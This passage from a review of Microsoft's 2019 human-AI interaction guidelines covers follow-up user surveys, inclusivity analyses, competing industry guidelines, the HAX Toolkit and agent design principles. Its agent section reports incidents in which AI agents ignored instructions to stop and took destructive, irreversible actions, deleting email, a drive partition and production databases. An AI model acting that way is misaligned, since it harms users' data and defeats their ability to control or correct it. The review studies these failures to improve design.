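The surveys for G2 and G16 failed because participants didn't perceive the intended difference between the products. For G2, the researchers described two apps that suggested slide designs. One introduced the designs with "Here are designs you might like" and the other with "Here are designs you will like". The word "might" was supposed to warn users that the AI could be wrong. Of the 60 people who passed the attention check, 22 could see no difference, and one asked, "Are you trolling me?" Another 20 noticed the different wording but didn't connect it with how well the apps worked.

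The failure leaves G2's effect on users untested, but it also bears on the 2019 study, in which a practitioner rated a music service's phrase "we think you'll like" as a clear application of G2. Amershi and colleagues printed the phrase as their example beside the guideline. Evidently, a trained evaluator can credit a product with following G2 because of a hedge that most users would overlook or misunderstand. Checking a product against the list is therefore no substitute for asking its users, and a team that wants people to know how often its AI fails will probably have to be much more explicit than that.

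In the G16 survey, both products had like and dislike buttons. One product displayed a message after each click, and the other briefly changed the color of the buttons. The color change was meant to violate the guideline by not conveying the consequences of a click, but most participants thought it conveyed something too. Some preferred it because they found the messages excessive. Pilot tests with five people per description hadn't revealed either problem.

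### Do the guidelines matter more when the AI is worse?

An easy way to correct errors might be more valuable in a product that makes many of them, so Li and colleagues tested whether following a guideline made a bigger difference to people who had read that the AI performed less well. Their appendix gives 208 such tests, 13 for each of the 16 surveys. Only six were statistically significant at the 5% level, two each for G11, G13 (learn from user behavior) and G15 (encourage feedback). Chance alone would produce about ten. Only the two for G13 reached even the "small" band.

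This is weak evidence against the idea, because the researchers doubt that their descriptions conveyed bad performance strongly enough. Participants noticed the sentence about mistakes, but they didn't experience the mistakes themselves. For the same reason, the surveys provide little evidence of how well the "when wrong" guidelines do their main job. People liked the idea of being able to dismiss or correct an AI, but the surveys didn't measure how much time or trouble this saves when the AI fails.

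Other results could also change with use. For example, 90% preferred an email app that notified them when its sorting changed (G18), but people who receive such notices every month may stop reading them. Li and colleagues cite research in which attitudes measured by factorial surveys predicted behavior, but acknowledge that nobody had yet shown this for people using a computer system. They recommend the method for comparing designs before a company pays to build them, not as a replacement for tests of working products.

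Participants also viewed AI more favorably than the American public did, according to the paper, and about 82% supported its development. All the products were office software or search engines, which the researchers chose because mistakes in them matter more than a bad song recommendation but less than a medical error.

### Who benefits most?

An average improvement can hide differences between users. In *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2024), Anderson, Noa Guevara and colleagues reanalyzed 1,016 of the same responses by how people approach technology, including how confident they are with computers and whether they learn by tinkering or by following steps. They give the most detail on attitudes to risk. For this analysis, they split the participants in each survey at the median into a more cautious and a less cautious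 group.

The 16 surveys each had 10 ratings, giving 160 comparisons. Following the guideline significantly improved the rating for both groups in 75 of them, for only the less cautious in 27 and for only the more cautious in 13. Neither group's rating changed significantly in 44, and in one the less cautious gave a lower rating. The most consistent gains came from G6, G7, G8, G9 and G15. Anderson and colleagues attribute these gains to the control that those guidelines give users. G4 again did little for either group. The analysis uses the same responses as the 2023 results, so it adds detail to them but doesn't independently confirm them.

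*Human-AI Interaction for Diverse Humans* (Anderson, Li and colleagues, 2021), an earlier analysis of the data, compared the two groups with each other. It found 33 disparities, and the cautious users gave the lower ratings in 30 of them. Some of these disparities appeared only when the product followed the guideline, because following it helped the less cautious users more. In the G11 survey, for instance, both groups felt more in control when an explanation was available, but most of those who still didn't feel in control were cautious users. Anderson, Li and colleagues suggest that such people may need to read the explanation itself before it reassures them.

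## How widely the guidelines are cited and used

Researchers often cite the guidelines and have reused their structure and test methods, but there is much less public evidence that products have changed because of them. It is also unclear how well rules written with autocomplete and recommendations in mind suit agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks and use tools on a person's behalf.

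### What the citation count measures

Crossref, where publishers register papers and their reference lists, listed 1,341 citations of the 2019 paper as of April 2026. It can count a citation only if the publisher has deposited the reference list and the entry matches the right paper. Google Scholar also includes theses, preprints and other online documents, so its totals are usually higher. The honorable mention that Amershi and colleagues received at CHI 2019 isn't evidence of later influence, because the conference awarded it before other researchers had time to use the paper.

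A citation doesn't show that anyone has applied the guidelines. Zhao and Xu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, compare AI products with ordinary software on five points, such as how they adapt and handle errors. They cite the 2019 paper on all five but don't mention any particular guideline in that comparison.

### Other companies' guidelines

Google and Apple published their own guidelines within weeks of Microsoft's. *A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* sorts the three companies' guidelines into 12 common categories.

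| Company | Guidelines | Organized by | Distinctive emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 18 | When each one matters to the user | Users' expectations and mental models |
| Google | 113 | Topics for the developer, such as data collection | Training data and the model |
| Apple | 59 | The system's inputs and outputs | Calibration, confidence and multiple options |

Nearly 40% of Microsoft's 18 guidelines concern expectations and mental models. Google's include advice on training, such as weighing precision (the share of the system's actions that people wanted) against recall (the share of wanted actions that the system took). This is the trade-off behind Horvitz's threshold, which Microsoft's list leaves out. All three companies gave extensive advice on errors.

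These percentages are only a rough guide to what each company considered important, because they give every rule equal weight. The sorting is also debatable. For example, the comparison puts G4 (show relevant information) under explainability, although showing local film times doesn't explain anything about the AI.

Weisz, He and colleagues at IBM argue in *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2024) that earlier guidelines leave a gap, because most concern AI that sorts things into classes, such as important and unimportant email. Generative AI produces text, images or code, and the same request can give a different result each time. False positives and false negatives have no clear meaning when the output is a picture.

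The IBM team proposed six principles with four strategies each. Three of the principles reinterpret older concerns: responsible design, mental models, and appropriate trust and reliance. The other three are specific to generative AI:

- **Generative variability.** Help people manage several different outputs, for instance by pointing out how they differ.
- **Co-creation.** Help people write effective prompts, and let them edit the result together with the AI.
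- **Imperfection.** Help people deal with outputs that don't match what they expected, for instance by flagging uncertainty.

The last of these broadens what counts as an error. An output may be flawed in itself, like code with a bug, or good but not what the person had in mind. Better models can reduce the flaws, but some mismatches will remain as long as people describe what they want imprecisely.

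Weisz and colleagues thought Microsoft's guidelines would be easier than Google's to adapt to generative AI, but saw problems with two of them. G1 (say what the system can do) is hard to follow when a model has abilities its developers didn't anticipate. G11 (explain what it did) may matter less to someone who just wants a good picture. They also recommended deliberate friction, features that slow people down at important decisions so that they check the output. Microsoft's G7 to G9 are all meant to make interaction quicker, which doesn't stop users from accepting wrong answers too readily.

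IBM's team borrowed heavily from the 2019 paper's methods. It worded its strategies as short instructions starting with a verb and used the same modified heuristic evaluation, with 18 practitioners finding 286 examples of IBM's principles in nine commercial products.

### From guidelines to products

Microsoft turned the guidelines into the Human-AI eXperience (HAX) Toolkit, which it released in July 2021. According to Microsoft's *The HAX Toolkit story*, teams that tried to apply the guidelines found that the guidelines affected what data to collect and how to train the model, so it was cheaper to plan for them early, with every discipline involved.

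Research outside Microsoft found a similar problem. Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Guidelines in Practice*, collected 249 distinct recommendations from Microsoft, Google, Apple and other industry sources. The recommendations covered what teams should do but not how designers and engineers should do it together. The researchers then interviewed 21 practitioners at 14 organizations. In one case, an AI team had developed its own categories for media content and asked a designer to fit them into a voice assistant. The labels meant little to users, so the team had to rework them and retrain the model. Conversely, an engineer who received overly detailed design documents complained, "Stop trying to do my job for me."

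The toolkit adds three tools to the guidelines. Microsoft's *Hands-on tools for building effective human-AI experiences* suggests using them in four steps. A team adding voice search to a shopping app, for example, might proceed as follows:

1. **Learn.** The team reads the guidelines and looks at examples in the Design Library, a searchable collection of solutions from existing products.
2. **Plan.** Designers, engineers and managers go through the Workbook together and choose which guidelines to implement first. They might pick G9 (easy correction), which could require the engineers to save the model's second and third guesses at what the user said.
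3. **Design.** The team returns to the Design Library for ways to implement its choices. An introductory blurb, for instance, is one of the patterns for G1.
4. **Prototype.** The Playbook generates likely failures of language-based systems, such as background noise or a transcription error, and the team plans how users will recover from each.

The Workbook, which Microsoft developed with more than 40 practitioners, most directly addresses the problem described in the interviews. But a planning session can't help much if a research team has already built the model, and Subramonyam and colleagues found that projects rarely began with users' needs. When the Design Library launched, its 33 patterns covered only eight of the 18 guidelines.

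Few detailed accounts of products changed by the guidelines seem to be public. Microsoft's launch article, *New toolkit aims to help teams create responsible human-AI experiences*, comes closest. It reports that the team behind Flagged Search, a feature of Microsoft's Family Safety app, used the Workbook to find where the system could go wrong and to explain it better to customers. A Microsoft security data team learned in its session that its existing solution would not solve the user's problem. Julie Stanford, who runs a design firm and teaches at Stanford University, used G1 and G2 to explain to a client that its users wrongly expected the product to learn from its mistakes.

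These examples suggest that the guidelines help teams notice problems. However, the examples all come from Microsoft's own publicity, and the article includes no description of any feature before and after the change and no measurement of whether users were better off.

IBM published somewhat more detail about its principles. Workshops with two of its product teams produced 46 and 56 design ideas. In another session, 62 people reviewed a recently released IBM product and found 10 usability problems. The product's designers added several of the recommendations to their roadmap, which is better evidence of influence on a product, though the changes may not have been implemented.

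### Do the guidelines suit agents?

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, argue that the 2019 guidelines were mainly for bounded tasks such as search and recommendation. A person can ignore a bad film recommendation, but an agent may have sent emails or spent money before anyone checks its work. It may also remember past sessions, share control with the user over a long task, and fail in ways that are hard to repair.

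Four of the 2019 authors (Amershi, Horvitz, Fourney and Weld), though not Nushi, had already made a similar point in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024). The paper sets out twelve problems and calls for new guidelines. Five of the problems concern what an agent should tell its user, such as what it is about to do and whether it has caused side effects. Three concern what the user needs to tell the agent, and four affect communication in both directions. The paper acknowledges that existing guidelines recommend that systems make their actions clear, but says they don't address the complexity of modern agents.

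An agent that reports too much can cause its user to miss something important. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an agent that manages social media accounts reports every minor change, and its overwhelmed user misses the notice that a post will now coincide with a sensitive event. Bansal and colleagues suggest that agents should ask permission for costly or irreversible actions and perhaps go ahead with the rest.

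This differs from G10, under which a system does less when it is unsure of the user's goal. Here, how harmful a mistake would be also matters, as in Horvitz's formula p* = a / (a + b), where a is the harm of acting wrongly, b is the harm of wrongly failing to act, and p* is how sure the system must be before it acts. If deleting a folder by mistake is 99 times as bad as failing to delete it, p* is 99/100. An agent that is 95% sure the user wants the folder deleted should then leave it alone or ask, even though it has little doubt about the user's goal.

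In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 reported incidents from two public databases using stages adapted from the 2019 guidelines. Many involved actions that the user couldn't easily dismiss or correct. An agent built on OpenClaw kept deleting a Meta employee's email although she repeatedly told it to stop. She had to get to her computer to end the process, and lost more than 200 messages. Google's Antigravity agent, while clearing one project's temporary files, deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin. A coding agent in Cursor deleted a company's database and backups in about nine seconds, which left no time to use a stop button.

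Wang and colleagues found 12 types of failure, all of which occurred both when people took part in every step and when the agent took the lead. This suggests that the older categories are still useful, although they describe it as a property of their taxonomy, not a finding about agents in general. They also had to merge the "initially" stage into "during interaction" because questions about what an agent is and can do keep arising while it works. The databases contain only publicly reported cases, so the figures don't measure how common each failure is.

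The incidents expose a limit of the 2019 approach. The team wanted rules that people could check on the screen, but an undo button works only if the agent has left something to restore. That depends on the agent's permissions and on how engineers have set up backups, which a designer inspecting the interface may never see.

### New principles for agents

Zhu and colleagues searched for research on agent design published since 2019 and narrowed 216 records down to 106 papers. From these they derived 14 principles, arranged under the same four stages as the guidelines. Three concern errors:

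- **Shared repair.** The user and the agent should both help to resolve a misunderstanding. This rests mainly on one study of conversational agents, in which people preferred sharing the work to having either side do all the adapting.
- **Recovery fitted to the type of failure.** Designers should give priority to preventing the most harmful errors. In one study, failing to act damaged trust less than taking a wrong action.
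- **Explanation joined with acknowledgement.** An agent should explain what went wrong and also acknowledge the mistake. One study found that explaining and expressing regret together restored trust best.

These principles are more about repairing a relationship than repairing damage. An apology doesn't recover a deleted folder, and restoring trust in an agent that will repeat its mistake could be harmful. Under a principle from the "over time" group, which is closer to Nushi's research, designers should put consistent behavior ahead of accuracy because people can adapt to predictable errors but not to random ones. The 2019 list has no such rule, although Nushi was studying the question at the time.

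Many of the 106 papers tested scripted or specialized agents that predate today's language models. Zhu and colleagues reply that principles of interaction outlast a particular technology because they reflect the relationship between people and agents, not the agent's inner workings. They argue that more capable agents make it even more important to set expectations, negotiate control and repair failures.

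Eight of the 2019 guidelines map to principles that Horvitz published twenty years earlier, which gives this argument some support. But the argument is stronger for general aims than for specific advice. People will still want to stop and correct an agent, but a study of how they rephrase a misunderstood question is little help in working out how to recover a deleted database. The same four researchers themselves argue in their later paper on incidents that giving an agent more autonomy changes the interaction.

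To show that the principles are useful, three of the authors rated nine agents on a scale from −2 (violated) to +2 (followed). The three highest and four lowest averages were as follows, with Manus and Claude Design in between.

| Agent | Purpose | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | General | +1.14 |
| Claude Chat | General | +0.64 |
| Claude Code | Coding | +0.43 |
| Ash | Mental health | −0.20 |
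| Pine AI | Personal finance | −0.25 |
| Consensus | Academic search | −0.31 |
| Character.ai | Companionship | −0.36 |

The agents did worst on preventing unhealthy dependency, averaging −1.22. Zhu and colleagues conclude that agents in emotionally sensitive or high-stakes settings follow the principles least.

The ratings are too limited to support much of a ranking. Each came from a single evaluator, who had helped write the principles and spent about an hour and a half on each agent. That is very little time to judge memory or dependency. The averages also cover different sets of principles, because some didn't apply to every agent. The principle on fitting recovery to the failure applied to only four of the nine agents, partly because evaluators found it hard to observe recovery without staging a failure. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) more directly has people try commercial agents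 on the kinds of tasks that companies advertise.

Some of the 2019 authors have since moved on to building such systems. *Magentic-UI* (2025), whose authors include Fourney and Amershi, describes an agent that drafts a plan and lets the user edit it before the agent acts. The user can add knowledge that the agent lacks and may then need to watch it less closely, provided it keeps to the plan. In one incident that Wang and colleagues collected, however, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database after its user had explicitly told it not to change anything.
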